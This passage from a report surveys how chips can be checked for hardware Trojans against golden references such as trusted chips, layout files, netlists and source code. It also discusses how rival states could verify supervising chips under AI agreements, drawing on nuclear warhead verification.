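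An inspector could use such a test on every chip and also delayer a random sample. The test would limit how large an undetected alteration could be, and the sample would limit how many chips could have an alteration too small for the test to detect. A few replaced cells in a handful of chips would probably still go undetected.

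## What can serve as the golden reference

Comparing a chip with a golden reference shows where the two differ, but not which one was altered. In the test with 40 planted differences, the researchers had altered the layouts, so every correct alarm marked a place where the chip was untouched and the reference was wrong. It is more dangerous for the chip and the reference to contain the same alteration, because the comparison then cannot detect it.

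An inspector needs a reference and a reason to believe it hasn't been tampered with. The reference can be a trusted chip, but one may not exist, which is known as the golden-chip problem. The inspector can instead use the layout file, the netlist or source code behind it, or other copies of the same cell.

### A trusted chip

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* defines a golden chip as one known to work as specified and to contain no malicious modifications. A golden chip has the practical advantage of coming from the same factory as the inspected chip, so both have the same rounded corners and cell interiors. The remaining differences are mostly dirt, process variation or tampering. The inspector delayers the golden chip once and keeps the images for later comparisons.

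The hard part is showing that any chip is golden. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor point out in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* that if someone puts a Trojan into the layout file, or the foundry alters the mask, every chip has it. Thorough testing doesn't settle the question either, because the Trojan may activate only on an event that no test produced. A match with a supposedly golden chip shows only that the two chips are alike, so it won't reveal an altered mask if both were made from it. The inspector still has to trust whoever vouches for the golden chip.

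If nobody can vouch for a chip, the inspector can still compare several chips with one another. When a share f of a large batch has the same alteration, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include both altered and unaltered ones is

P = 1 − f<sup>n</sup> − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

A sample of ten chips has a 99.8% chance of including both altered and unaltered chips if half the batch is altered, and a 9.6% chance if one chip in a hundred is. The chance is zero if every chip is altered, though checking a single chip against a sound layout would then be enough to detect the tampering. If the chips do differ, the inspector still has to find out which ones to reject, since the larger group may be the altered one.

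Chips from a trusted foundry would not help much as a golden reference. Baker and colleagues mention the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source of trusted hardware. But each foundry has its own cells and layer dimensions, so a chip from one would differ almost everywhere from the same design made by another.

Electrical detection methods need golden chips, and earlier papers suggested using reverse engineering to identify chips free of Trojans. In *On Application of One-class SVM to Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection*, Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2014) found no earlier paper that explained how to do this accurately and efficiently. Their own method compares images with the designer's layout. Once a chip has passed such a comparison, its images can serve as the reference for later chips, so the inspector doesn't have to explain the same harmless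 differences every time. However, any alteration missed in the first chip becomes part of the reference, and if it came from the mask, every later chip will match it.

### The layout file

*Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* proposes comparing the original layout data with the layout recovered from a chip to prove that nobody modified the chip. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues assume that the user has a golden layout or image and distrusts only the foundry. They say this situation is common among organizations that design their own chips but need an outside foundry to make them. A company that buys someone else's processor normally has no layout to compare it with.

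If the images match the design file, the factory built what the file specifies, as far as the images can show. The comparison can't detect an alteration that was already in the file, so the inspector has to trust the designers, the makers of their software, and everyone who has had access to the file.

The reference also has to be the designer's copy of the file, not the foundry's. If someone intercepts the file on its way to the foundry and adds a Trojan, the chip will match the foundry's copy but not the designer's. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting the file against changes during submission and keeping a traceable log of edits. Recording a hash before manufacture would let the inspector confirm later that the file is the same one, but not that it was clean when the hash was recorded.

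### What the factory adds and withholds

Even an untampered chip does not look exactly like the designer's file. One reason is fill, small pieces of metal with no electrical function. Foundries polish each layer flat, and fill keeps the polishing even by adding metal to areas that have too little. IHP's *Filler Generation*, a guide from a German research institute that also makes chips, states that the institute will reject designs that do not meet its density requirements. It describes an open-source program that designers can use to add the fill themselves. The designer's file then includes that fill, but it lacks any fill the foundry adds later.

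Fill can add millions of extra shapes to a single layer. Suppose a foundry requires metal to cover 30% of every 100 by 100 µm square, and the wiring covers only 12%. The fill must cover the remaining 1,800 µm², which takes 1,800 pieces of 1 µm² each, or 18 million pieces per square centimetre. An inspector who flagged every piece as added metal would have too many to investigate, but ignoring all of them would let an attacker disguise a wire as a row of touching pieces.

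A better solution is to ask the foundry for the file with the fill included. Software can compare it with the designer's file and confirm that the foundry added only pieces that touch no wire or via. The inspector can then compare the chip with the completed file without having to trust the foundry about the fill. Fill that the designers intended to connect to ground would need its own rule.

Mask corrections cause a different kind of discrepancy. Optical printing rounds corners and shortens narrow lines, so foundry software distorts the shapes on the mask to bring the printed result closer to the layout. Comparing the mask with the layout would therefore flag a large share of the shapes on an untampered chip. The finished chip matches the layout better than the mask does, but not exactly. Bao and colleagues note that naively matching a layout with images of a real chip always produces a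 mismatch.

It is harder to find a reference for the interiors of the cells, because the designers may not have them. A foundry or library vendor can give designers only the outline and connection points of each cell and insert the rest later. The reference patterns then have to come from images of a chip, and a match shows only that cells with the usual appearance are in the right places. If the foundry had changed the interior of every copy of one cell type, the comparison would not detect it.

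Dorschel and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the attacker only swaps cells from the foundry's existing library. They consider practical defences infeasible against an unrestricted attacker. If a separate company designed the library, its drawings would be an independent reference for the cells' interiors. If the foundry designed it, the inspector could still have an expert work out from the drawings what each of the few hundred cell types does.

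Factories also program finished chips individually, for example by burning fuses that store a serial number or switch off a faulty part. The layout shows where each fuse is but not whether it should be burned. To check the fuses, the inspector needs a record of that chip's intended settings. This matters if a fuse controls a security feature, because two chips with identical layouts can then behave differently.

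### From the layout to the netlist

A layout with millions of cells is difficult for a person to understand, so a backdoor in it could go unnoticed. After comparing the chip with the layout, Baker and colleagues therefore also check that the layout matches the claimed netlist and contains no analog additions.

The inspector could also skip the layout, extract a netlist from the images and compare it with the claimed netlist. Bao and colleagues warn that this comparison can miss a wire that someone has thinned to make it fail early, because a netlist records which components a wire connects but not how wide the wire is. Extracting a circuit from images is also far more error-prone than comparing the images with a layout.

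If the inspector compares the chip with the layout and then the layout with the netlist, noise affects only the first comparison. The layout file has no dust or scratches, so the inspector can require it to match the netlist exactly. Chip designers already run this second check, called layout versus schematic, before they send a file to the foundry. The software finds a transistor wherever a drawn gate crosses active silicon, follows the metal and vias from there, and lists the components and connections.

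The comparison ignores the names of the wires. Suppose the netlist contains a NAND gate with inputs a and b, followed by an inverter with output y. In the layout, the software finds a NAND gate with inputs 12 and 15, followed by an inverter with output 40. The two circuits match if 12 can be replaced by a, 15 by b and 40 by y everywhere in the design. If wire 40 also runs to a third gate that is missing from the netlist, the circuits won't match however the wires are renamed.

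The check can also catch swaps that don't show up in images. In the altered Ibex processor core, buffers had replaced two inverters, and the vias of both cell types looked the same from the back of the chip. But a buffer's transistors are connected differently from an inverter's, so if the altered file were the claimed layout and contained the cell interiors, the software would report the difference from the original netlist.

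Analog additions need separate attention because a netlist of logic gates does not represent them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* describes a Trojan with a small analog trigger that an attacker can add to a processor's finished layout. An ordinary user program can then set it off. Software that looks only for known logic cells might skip the trigger as unidentified, so the inspector should require an explanation for every shape in the layout, including those that belong to no cell or listed wire.

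### Re-running the design tools

Baker and colleagues describe another way to link the layout to the design, which is to rerun the design software. The inspector generates a netlist and layout from the source code and compares the new layout with the claimed one. If the files are identical, the claimed layout almost certainly came from that source code and those tools.

If the files differ, the inspector has learned very little, because a circuit has a vast number of acceptable layouts and the software may not choose the same one twice. The software runs on many processors at once, and the order in which they finish can affect where a cell is placed. Moving one cell then displaces its neighbours and their wires. Baker and colleagues warn that re-running the tools may be nondeterministic, because they run in parallel for efficiency, and also expensive. They cite Amazon's cloud business, which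 gives a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 parallel computing cores for a single modern design.

Designers might be able to make layout generation repeatable by recording the software versions, random starting values and division of work. Even then, a malicious design tool would insert the same backdoor in both runs, so the layout files would match. A tool from another company would not help, because it would produce a different layout.

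Extracting the circuit from the layout avoids this problem. A given set of shapes forms only one circuit, so extraction tools from different companies should find the same components and connections. If two tools agree, that is good evidence that the extracted circuit is correct, unless both makers are compromised. Extraction is the better basis for an inspection, and re-running the design tools is a useful extra check when the designers have made the results repeatable.

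Extraction from images is less dependable. Karadağ and colleagues examined the 30 tools, datasets and other materials that hardware reverse engineering researchers had published, and could reproduce key results with only seven. They suggest that some image errors may be easier to correct in the netlist. An inspector should check such corrections against the images, because software that corrects every odd connection might remove the evidence of a Trojan.

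### The source code

The netlist is itself the output of software, so it could contain a backdoor that the source code does not. *Integrity at Every Link* (Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers) recommends equivalence checking, which tries to prove mathematically that descriptions of a design from any two stages produce the same results. For example, "not (a and b)" and "(not a) or (not b)" use different gates but give the same result for all four combinations of a and b.

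For larger circuits, the software treats the two circuits as formulas f and g and searches for an input x with f(x) ≠ g(x), rather than trying every input. Even if a Trojan changes the output for just one of 2<sup>65</sup> inputs, a solver can derive that input from the formulas. If no such input exists, the solver can prove it. But on some large circuits, it runs out of time or memory before it can do either.

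Such a match proves that the netlist computes what the source code describes. It would not reveal an added circuit that leaks a key through the chip's power consumption without changing any outputs. The stricter comparison of components and connections would reveal that circuit if someone added it to the layout, but not if it was already in the netlist.

Reimann and colleagues want to extend equivalence checking from the specification to the finished chip. The chip comes with no formal description, so reverse engineering has to supply one, and they conclude that this would have to become automatic, error-free and non-destructive. The two-step check of Baker and colleagues needs only a reliable comparison between images and a layout, but they still list checking a scanned chip against its source code among the open research problems.

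### Other copies of the same cell

A chip that contains thousands of copies of a cell can supply its own reference for that cell. Averaging 50 copies, as Dorschel and colleagues do, removes most of the noise. A match then shows that a cell resembles the others with the same label. The inspector must assume that most copies are unaltered and that the labels in the layout are correct.

This is safer for cell types with many copies on the chip. One type of XOR gate appears 5,379 times on the 28 nm chip, so an attacker would have to change about 2,700 of them to make the altered shape the norm. But one type of buffer on the same chip appears only once, so a replacement would be compared only with itself.

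That buffer also has the same pattern of vias as a type of inverter with 1,398 copies. An inspector can't tell from the images alone whether the two types really look alike or whether an inverter is in the buffer's place. The library's drawing of the buffer or an electrical test of that part of the circuit might settle the question.

The same approach works for larger blocks. An AI processor repeats the same computing core many times, so the inspector can compare the cores with each other. This would reveal a change to one core even without the layout. It would miss a change to all of them, which a foundry could make with little extra effort because the layout file can store the core once and place it many times. It also can't check parts that appear only once, such as the circuit that protects the keys.

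### Methods that need no golden chip

Most methods that researchers call golden-chip-free use electrical measurements. They still need a reference, but it comes from a source other than a trusted chip.

Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, compare one region of a chip with another. They run inputs that activate one region at a time and measure the current I. For regions i and j they calculate

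S<sub>ij</sub> = (I<sub>i</sub> − I<sub>j</sub>) / I<sub>i</sub>

Suppose an adder normally draws 10 mA and a subtractor 12 mA, so S is −0.2. On another Trojan-free chip, process variation raises both currents by 20%, to 12 and 14.4 mA, and S is still −0.2. A Trojan in the first chip's subtractor would raise its current to 12.6 mA. That is less than the subtractor draws on the second chip, so the current alone would not reveal the Trojan, but S would change to −0.26.

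Du's team reports finding Trojans that took up less than 0.01% of the circuit's area, in designs that included a processor core of about 100,000 transistors. But the method needs a threshold for how large a change in S is suspicious. That threshold comes from simulations or from several chips already known to be golden, so without a trusted simulation, the method still requires golden chips.

Li and colleagues take their reference from a simulation model. During design, they add small sensor circuits that imitate common sequences of gates. After manufacture, they measure the delay of each sensor, use these delays to predict the delay of a longer path through the chip, and compare the prediction with the path's measured delay. A Trojan on the path adds delay, so the chip is suspect if the predicted and measured ranges do not overlap.

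In simulations of ten circuits at the 90 nm node, this method detected between 50% and 85% of Trojans on the paths, averaging 71%. The average without the sensors was about 65%, so most of the detection came from the simulation model. An attacker can also put the Trojan in a sensor instead of a path, and the method detected 58% to 97% of those cases. A Trojan that slows both the path and the sensor is more likely to escape detection, because the prediction and the measurement shift together. The inspector also has to trust the model, which usually depends on data from the foundry.

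Images of a chip don't show currents or delays, but both ideas have a counterpart in imaging. Neighbouring cells tend to have similar brightness and amounts of leftover material, just as neighbouring regions have similar process variation, so comparing a cell with nearby copies cancels some of the differences that would cause false alarms. An inspector can also compare the real image with a model's prediction of how the drawn shapes should look after printing and under the microscope. But a model trained on images of the chips under inspection may learn to treat an alteration as normal.

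Bao and colleagues developed a method that compares images of a chip with its layout and needs no golden chip. They divide each layer into squares and draw a smaller and a larger version of every shape to allow for variation. If the layout has a wire 100 nm wide and the margin is 10 nm on each side, the real wire should fill a strip 80 nm wide and stay within one 120 nm wide. A 90 nm wire passes, while a wire thinned to 60 nm fills only three quarters of the inner strip. Software learns the usual range of such measurements and flags squares outside it. They report high accuracy for added, deleted and weakened structures, but tested the method only in simulations, with circuits of 50 to just over 100,000 gates.

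Other researchers combine tests with images. Shi, Vashistha and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Golden Gates*, partly because a golden chip might not be available. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Using Combined Self-Testing and Imaging* describes reference circuits that designers build into the chip. A self-test checks that these circuits work, and their images then show what authentic cells look like on that chip.

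This could help when the foundry withholds the cell interiors, because the inspector judges whether a reference cell is genuine by its behaviour. A match proves only that a cell looks like one that passed the test, so the inspector has to trust the test. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* warns that an attacker can also modify detection circuits during manufacture. The inspector would still mistake cells that look alike for one another, and would still accept a cell that works correctly but also leaks information.

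### A perfect match with a backdoor in the layout

Comparing a chip with its claimed layout cannot reveal a backdoor that is also in the layout. For example, a security chip that signs records with a secret key might output the key whenever it receives one particular 64-bit number. If the layout includes this backdoor, an inspector could image every layer without losing a cell and find that every via and wire matches. Whether any later check finds the backdoor depends on when it entered the design.

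| Where the backdoor entered | Chip against layout | Layout against netlist | Netlist against source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| While making the layout | Match | Difference | Match |
| While generating the netlist | Match | Match | Difference |
| In the source code | Match | Match | Match |

If the layout software added the backdoor, extracting the circuit reveals gates that the netlist lacks. The extraction tool should come from a different company, since a vendor that hid a circuit with one program could hide it with another. If the backdoor was added while software was generating the netlist, equivalence checking should find the 64-bit number as an input for which the netlist and the source code produce different outputs.

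No comparison can find a backdoor in the source code, because every later version reproduces it. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often distrust only the manufacturer or the companies that assemble and test the chip. If the designer is also untrusted, the inspector has to examine the design itself. Baker and colleagues suggest test cases, attempts by experts to break the design, and formal verification (proving that the design has a stated property).

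For the signing chip, the property could be that the key never affects any output except through a signature. A solver trying to prove this would find the 64-bit number as a counterexample. But the proof covers only the stated properties. Suppose the designer made the chip choose its key from only 2<sup>32</sup> possibilities, about 4.3 billion. The property would still hold because the key would never leave the chip, yet an attacker could try every key on an ordinary computer. To catch this, the inspector would have to state a separate requirement for how the chip generates its keys. Baker's team proposes formal verification only for narrow designs, and expects even that to require better automated provers.

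## When rival states dispute the reference

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limits on AI. One of them, the Prover, keeps 10,000 small supervising chips in its data centres to sign records of what the AI chips beside them run. A company in the Prover's country designed the supervising chip, and a foundry in a third country made it at the 28 nm node. The other state, the Verifier, draws one chip at random, delayers it and reports that twelve working cells sit where its copy of the layout has filler, and that one wire in the signing circuit is 35 nm wide instead of 50 nm. The Prover denies any tampering, and the two states are soon arguing over four questions.

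| Question | The Verifier's view | The Prover's view |
|---|---|---|
| Which file is the reference? | The layout that the Prover handed over in January | A corrected layout from March, which includes the twelve cells |
| Is the design innocent? | The twelve cells could be a backdoor | They are a circuit for factory tests |
| Is the difference tampering? | Someone thinned the wire to make it fail | The wire has a manufacturing flaw |
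| Was the inspection honest? | The images show the chip as it was | The Verifier damaged the wire or edited the image |

### The file and the design

The states can prevent the argument over the file if, before the foundry makes the masks, the designers calculate a hash of the final layout and both states record it. Any file later presented as the reference has to produce the same hash. In the example, the March file counts only if its hash was on record before manufacture. Otherwise the Prover could write a new layout to fit whatever the inspection found. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions in parallel for extra assurance. The states also need exact copies of the file. GDSII files store the time of the last change, so saving an unchanged layout again can change the hash.

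A legitimate product can have more than one reference. Baochip, a company in Singapore, sells the Baochip-1x microcontroller in a package meant to make inspection easy. The die has two versions that run the same software, but the newer one has better protection for a memory setting. An inspector with only the newer layout would find real differences in an untampered older chip. Each version therefore needs its own hash, and the list of chips should state each chip's version.

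If the hash of the March file was on record, the twelve cells match the reference, and the states can only dispute what the cells do. If the designers publish the whole design, both states and any independent expert can study it for as long as they like. That makes a backdoor riskier to plant but doesn't rule one out, and published designs are often incomplete. Baochip calls its design "mostly open" because it has published the source code for most of the computing logic but not for everything on the die.

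A suspicious inspector would also have grounds to dispute the Baochip-1x. Another company, Crossbar, paid for the masks and let Baochip add its processor to the same die. During testing, workers burn fuses that switch off Crossbar's features, leaving what Baochip calls "dead silicon". Baochip says this is standard industry practice. A rival state would see a second processor that supposedly does nothing, and would have to confirm on every chip that the right fuses are burnt.

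It would help if the states had this argument before the chips are made. The agreement could let either state demand the removal of any circuit it doesn't understand. Leaving out a test circuit makes defects harder to find, but that is a smaller problem than a dispute over 10,000 installed chips. Publication has a drawback too, because it helps attackers prepare. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an adversary can secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of a verification system.

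### The thin wire

The states can agree in advance how far a wire may deviate, for example by measuring a batch of chips that both accept as ordinary. If the limit is 20%, a 50 nm wire that measures 35 nm fails. The measurement doesn't show why the wire is thin, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A state that can explain away every anomaly as a malfunction has little to fear from getting caught, but if its rival treats every anomaly as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement.

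Cankaya wants the states to test the system for typical false alarms, then agree on a series of increasingly deep investigations that always ends in a finding of error or malice. That may not be possible with chips. The obvious next step is to image the same wire on five more chips. If it is thin on all of them, the cause is probably the mask, but an accidental flaw in a mask can look just like sabotage. If the wire is normal on all five, the first chip may have had a random defect, or someone may have altered that chip alone.

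The states could instead decide whether to keep using a chip separately from whether to accuse the Prover. A chip outside the tolerance would go out of service whatever the cause, and the Verifier would accuse the Prover only if such chips turned up too often. If two in a hundred chips from ordinary production had a wire outside the tolerance in the signing circuit, a random sample of 100 chips would contain ten or more of them only about once in 30,000 tries. Ansari similarly argues that AI governance hardware in general should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, and need not make it impossible.

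The Prover also says that the Verifier damaged the wire while polishing or edited the image. Nobody can re-examine the wire, because delayering has destroyed the chip. If the Prover delayers another chip in its own laboratory and finds a normal wire, the two chips may differ. Separate inspections work much better against an altered mask, since each state can find the same change on its own chip with its own equipment, without having to trust the other.

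If the states dispute a single chip, both have to image the same surfaces. An electron microscope doesn't remove the layer it images, so each state could bring one to a shared laboratory and image every layer before anyone polishes it away. This doubles the imaging time but gives each state its own pictures to analyse with its own software. Both would have to watch the polishing, because an operator could damage a wire before either microscope has imaged it.

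A neutral laboratory could provide the room and do the polishing, or inspect the chip alone if the rivals refuse to work together. The rivals can test its work by planting differences for it to find. But a foreign intelligence service could pressure its staff or break into its computers, and the staff would learn whatever secrets the chip contains. Even an honest laboratory could report only that the wire is thin and that the twelve cells match the March file. It would be no better able than the rivals to tell who thinned the wire or whether the cells are harmless.

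### If only one state has a synchrotron

X-ray ptychography leaves the imaged piece whole, so a second team can check it. But both teams need a synchrotron, and Huang points out that there are few in the world. The United States and China both have new ones, but other pairs of rivals may have less equal access.

If only one state has a suitable synchrotron, the other can't repeat its scans. The other state could refuse to accept synchrotron images as evidence, and both would then use electron microscopes instead. That would be fair, but they would lose the only method that can image the same circuit more than once. It would be better to scan the piece at a synchrotron in a third country, with staff from both states accompanying it the whole way, including during the scan.

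The state without a synchrotron could also use decoys to test whether the operators report honestly. It would cut the same spot out of the disputed chip and nine others, thin the wire in some of the nine with an ion beam, and give the operators all ten samples labeled only with codes. To hide a thin wire in the disputed chip, the operators would have to guess which sample came from it, and a false report on a decoy would expose them. The test fails if the ion beam leaves marks that the operators can recognize.

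Even with honest operators, the state that owns the synchrotron would learn a lot about its rival's chips, and the rival would learn much less in return.

### What an image gives away

An image detailed enough to rule out tampering also shows how to copy much of the chip. The cells and wires reveal the design, and the shapes, materials and thicknesses of the layers reveal the factory's process. A chip taken from service may also hold a secret key in its fuses. Harack and colleagues expect leading designers and foundries to resist joint verification of chip production, because their lead depends partly on trade secrets. Their governments would see disclosure as an economic and perhaps a military risk. A foundry based in neither rival state may have the most to lose.

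Baker and colleagues think the loss from disclosing a chip's design may be smaller than it appears. Much of the design information for leading AI chips has reportedly been stolen already, and more openness could give customers more confidence in a product's security. A state with the equipment to inspect a chip can also buy one and image it without asking, as Levi and Aeppli's team did with an Intel processor. Disclosure would also give that state the layout file, the source code and an explanation of each part. If the chip is not on sale, however, the inspection itself would reveal design information the state could not get by buying one.

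The Prover could reveal only part of the layout. Harack and colleagues describe how a Prover can hand over hashes of many pieces of data and later reveal only the few pieces that the Verifier picks. For a chip, the Prover could divide the layout into 10,000 tiles and hash each one together with a secret random number, so that nobody can test guesses about a tile's content. A neutral laboratory would then image only the 100 tiles that the Verifier picks. This would expose 1% of the design, but the laboratory would have a 99% chance of missing twelve cells added in a single tile.

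Keeping the images in a sealed room protects more of the design while still allowing all of it to be checked. Cankaya proposes such a room for auditing AI computations. Each state has its own computer inside, both computers receive the same secret data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. A chip comparison could work the same way, with the microscope inside the room and only a list of mismatched cells leaving it.

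People from both sides would still have to look at the flagged cells. Dorschel and colleagues had 91 false alarms among the 1.47 million cells on their 28 nm chip, so showing all of them would expose about 0.006% of the cells. The Prover would also have to keep or destroy the Verifier's computer and the microscope's memory afterwards.

Using separate computers also avoids a circular argument. Baker and colleagues warn that privacy-preserving software is secure only on hardware that the Verifier already has other reasons to trust. In the sealed room, each state has to trust only the computer it brought.

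### Comparing warheads without revealing them

Nuclear inspectors have also struggled with having both a doubtful reference and a secret design. Past treaties largely avoided the problem. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that agreements between Washington and Moscow focused more on missiles and bombers than on warheads, partly because it was hard to check a warhead without revealing its design. The most recent of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

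Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more encouraging about the precedent. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, and the two superpowers told each other where their weapon bases were. The study concludes that secrecy could be manageable for AI too, if someone develops private and secure ways to inspect the chips. But on-site inspections under the weapons treaties mostly involved simple measurements, so they are weak evidence that states would accept images of every wire.

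For future treaties, researchers propose comparing each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that every comparison depends on the template's authenticity, and leaves open how to establish it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes choosing a weapon at random to serve as the template and moving it under joint custody. A weapon from a deployed missile is probably real, because a state that armed its missiles with fakes would give up its deterrent.

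This reasoning doesn't work for chips. A fake warhead lacks something that a real one needs, so its owner would not want it on a missile. An altered chip may have something extra and still do its job well, so a chip picked at random from a busy data centre could easily contain a backdoor. If the Prover used the same chip in its own secret systems, that would suggest the Prover trusts it not to leak, but the Verifier worries that the chip signs false records on the Prover's behalf.

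Once both sides accept a template, they can compare other warheads with it without seeing the design of either. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, demonstrated a physical version. Their detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike, and no electronics that either side could tamper with. For one template and one inspected warhead, the procedure is roughly as follows:

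1. Both sides agree on the number of bubbles that each detector should show if nothing stands between it and the neutron source, for example 1,200.
2. The owner privately preloads two sets of detectors with the complement of the warhead's image. Where the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, the detector starts with 500.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the inspected warhead.
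4. The owner exposes both warheads to the neutrons, and each side measures the strength of the source with its own instrument.
5. Both sides compare the bubble counts with the agreed number.

If the warheads are the same, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, give or take 35 (√1,200). The inspector could have predicted this before measuring anything, so the result reveals nothing about the design. A fake that lets through only enough neutrons for 600 bubbles at one spot would produce a total of 1,100 there, which is 100 below the expected number and almost three times the usual fluctuation.

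A cheating owner could preload one set of detectors to suit the fake. But the inspector has an even chance of putting that set behind the template, where it would give the wrong count. If the test misses a mismatch with probability β, and the owner presents n items of which only the template is real, the chance of getting away with it is

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

For ten items and β = 10%, P is 19%. Three independent rounds reduce it to 0.7%. The two sides decide in the treaty how large a difference counts as significant and which error rates they accept. They would have to make similar decisions for a chip.

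Philippe and colleagues used seven detectors to test the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. An identical pattern gave a flat result, and three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. In the fourth, an aluminium cube had replaced a steel one, and the difference was small enough to arise by chance 1.3% of the time.

The method would be much harder to use on chip images, because it hides the design only if the two items are practically identical, and even untampered chips differ at the scale of their wires. If a wire is 5 nm wider on the second chip, or the chips are slightly out of line, the image and its complement no longer cancel and the edges of the wires appear in the result. The inspector would then learn part of the design and still have to decide which of the leftover lines mean tampering. Blurring the images enough to hide ordinary variation would hide a replaced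 cell too. The method would also miss an altered mask, as would any comparison of one chip with another.

Encrypted computation may suit chips better. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes running a neural network on data that stay encrypted. Software of this kind could in principle apply a tolerance before giving its answer, so it would not have to reveal ordinary variation. But encryption doesn't show that the data came from the chip being inspected, so the Verifier would still have to trust the microscope.

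A microscope contains its own chips, and someone has to trust those too. Kowitt and colleagues say current techniques can't confirm the absence of hidden logic among millions of transistors at around 50 nm. That seems too pessimistic for destructive inspection, since Puschner and colleagues found every replaced cell on their 90, 65 and 40 nm chips. However, a delayered chip can't go back into an instrument. Kowitt and colleagues therefore built their warhead detector's electronics from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, which both sides can X-ray or take apart. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them.

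A saboteur could still slip in a bad part, and rules on where the parts come from are left to negotiation. Nobody is likely to build an electron microscope this way, so rivals who want images of a chip will have to bring their own instruments.

### Do both sides need to trust the same chip?

Baker and colleagues, writing in July 2025, think that states could eventually clear chips by inspecting them. The designers would disclose the design, inspectors would delayer a random sample to check that the chips match it, experts would search the design for weaknesses, and the states would fix or withdraw whatever fails. Each step builds on existing practice, since companies already reverse-engineer chips for lawsuits and open designs for security circuits exist. They call the delayering and scanning technically ambitious, but the agreement wouldn't depend on them alone, because security features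 in the AI chips are one of six largely independent layers in their plan. If those features fail, the states still have external devices, whistleblowers, interviews and their intelligence services.

For advanced chips, Harack and colleagues, also in July 2025, consider a finished chip the wrong place to start, because destroying a sample doesn't verify the chips in service. Rival states could instead design and build the chips together. Joint oversight in the factory could cover every chip, not just a sample, and might catch a changed doping recipe that no image would show. It would also let the states build verification into the fastest chips.

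Harack and colleagues point out that the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, also needed purpose-built inspection equipment, and that work on the equipment began years before the signing. The main obstacle is that nobody yet has a way to oversee advanced chip production jointly without exposing trade secrets. Joint American and Chinese oversight would also be awkward because the leading foundry is in Taiwan, which China claims.

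Cankaya advises researchers to stop pursuing general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and, by Cankaya's account, failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. In the proposed system, each state relies only on its own chips. Devices on the data centre's network cables calculate hashes of the traffic, and both states store the hashes. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover brings the matching data into a sealed room, where each state's computer repeats the AI computation and checks the result against the stored hashes.

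The only parts both sides have to inspect contain no digital logic. One is a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which sends the same light to both states. An inspector can check it with an ordinary microscope. The states could add the whole system to existing data centres, and Cankaya hopes it can be installed within months for less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware.

If this works, most disputes over golden references never arise, because neither state has to clear the other's chips. But the proposal is a working draft. The system needs constant physical guarding, and its AI computations must give repeatable results. If the two computers disagree, the states face the attribution problem again. A state without its own chip factories would also have to rely on an ally's.

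The three proposals differ on whether inspection can ever show that a finished chip has not been tampered with. Baker and colleagues expect that inspecting a sample could give enough confidence, Harack and colleagues doubt this for advanced chips, and Cankaya treats any foreign chip as untrusted even after inspection. The proposals also differ on who has to reveal secrets. The designer gives up the most under disclosure, the foundry gives up the most under joint production, and separate equipment exposes neither chip design.

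The imaging results so far support Baker and colleagues for small chips at 28 nm and above, especially for detecting an altered mask, but support Harack and colleagues where one altered chip among thousands could do the damage. Cankaya's rule is stricter than the evidence requires for a small chip with a published design, but a state that can make its own chips loses little by following it. The proposals overlap. Baker and colleagues also want monitoring devices outside the AI chips, and Harack and colleagues mention designs that leave the AI chip outside the part of the system that both sides must trust.

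### Chips made for inspection

Harack and colleagues expect that chips simple enough to inspect will be slower, and that AI chips and the links between them will slow the most. States could therefore leave the AI chips unchanged and simplify only the chip that supervises them. That chip could resemble the Baochip-1x, whose package lets infrared light reach the die from the back. *Baochip-1x* reports that TSMC makes it at 22 nm and traces the project to worries about mass surveillance by states. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* reports that it is described as the first production-qualified chip engineered specifically for non-destructive verification. A small circuit board carrying the chip costs $9.50.

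*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) estimates how much an attacker could still hide in this chip. Extra memory is a useful test case because it could hold malicious code. A few added kilobytes would not noticeably change the die's size or power use, and a designer could keep the extra memory off until someone enters a secret sequence. But even the smallest memory block is large in an infrared image, so anyone can count the blocks and compare the number with the source code.

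The columns inside each block are visible too, but the rows are not, and someone at the foundry might add an extra row. The post calls it a coin toss whether infrared would show this, then says that it definitely would on older nodes and probably would at 22 nm. An attacker could hide at most a few dozen bytes this way. A 256-bit secret key needs only 32 bytes, but the attacker would also have to hide the circuitry that uses it.

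The great advantage of infrared imaging for rival states is that each can check every chip where it is installed with its own camera, so neither has to accept the other's images. Ordinary variations in wire width also don't show up. Publishing the chip's design removes most of the secrecy problem and makes the method more effective, since Huang notes that with a closed design the inspector doesn't know what to look for. But infrared would still miss a few replaced cells or a change in doping, so the states would also have to delayer a sample of the chips.

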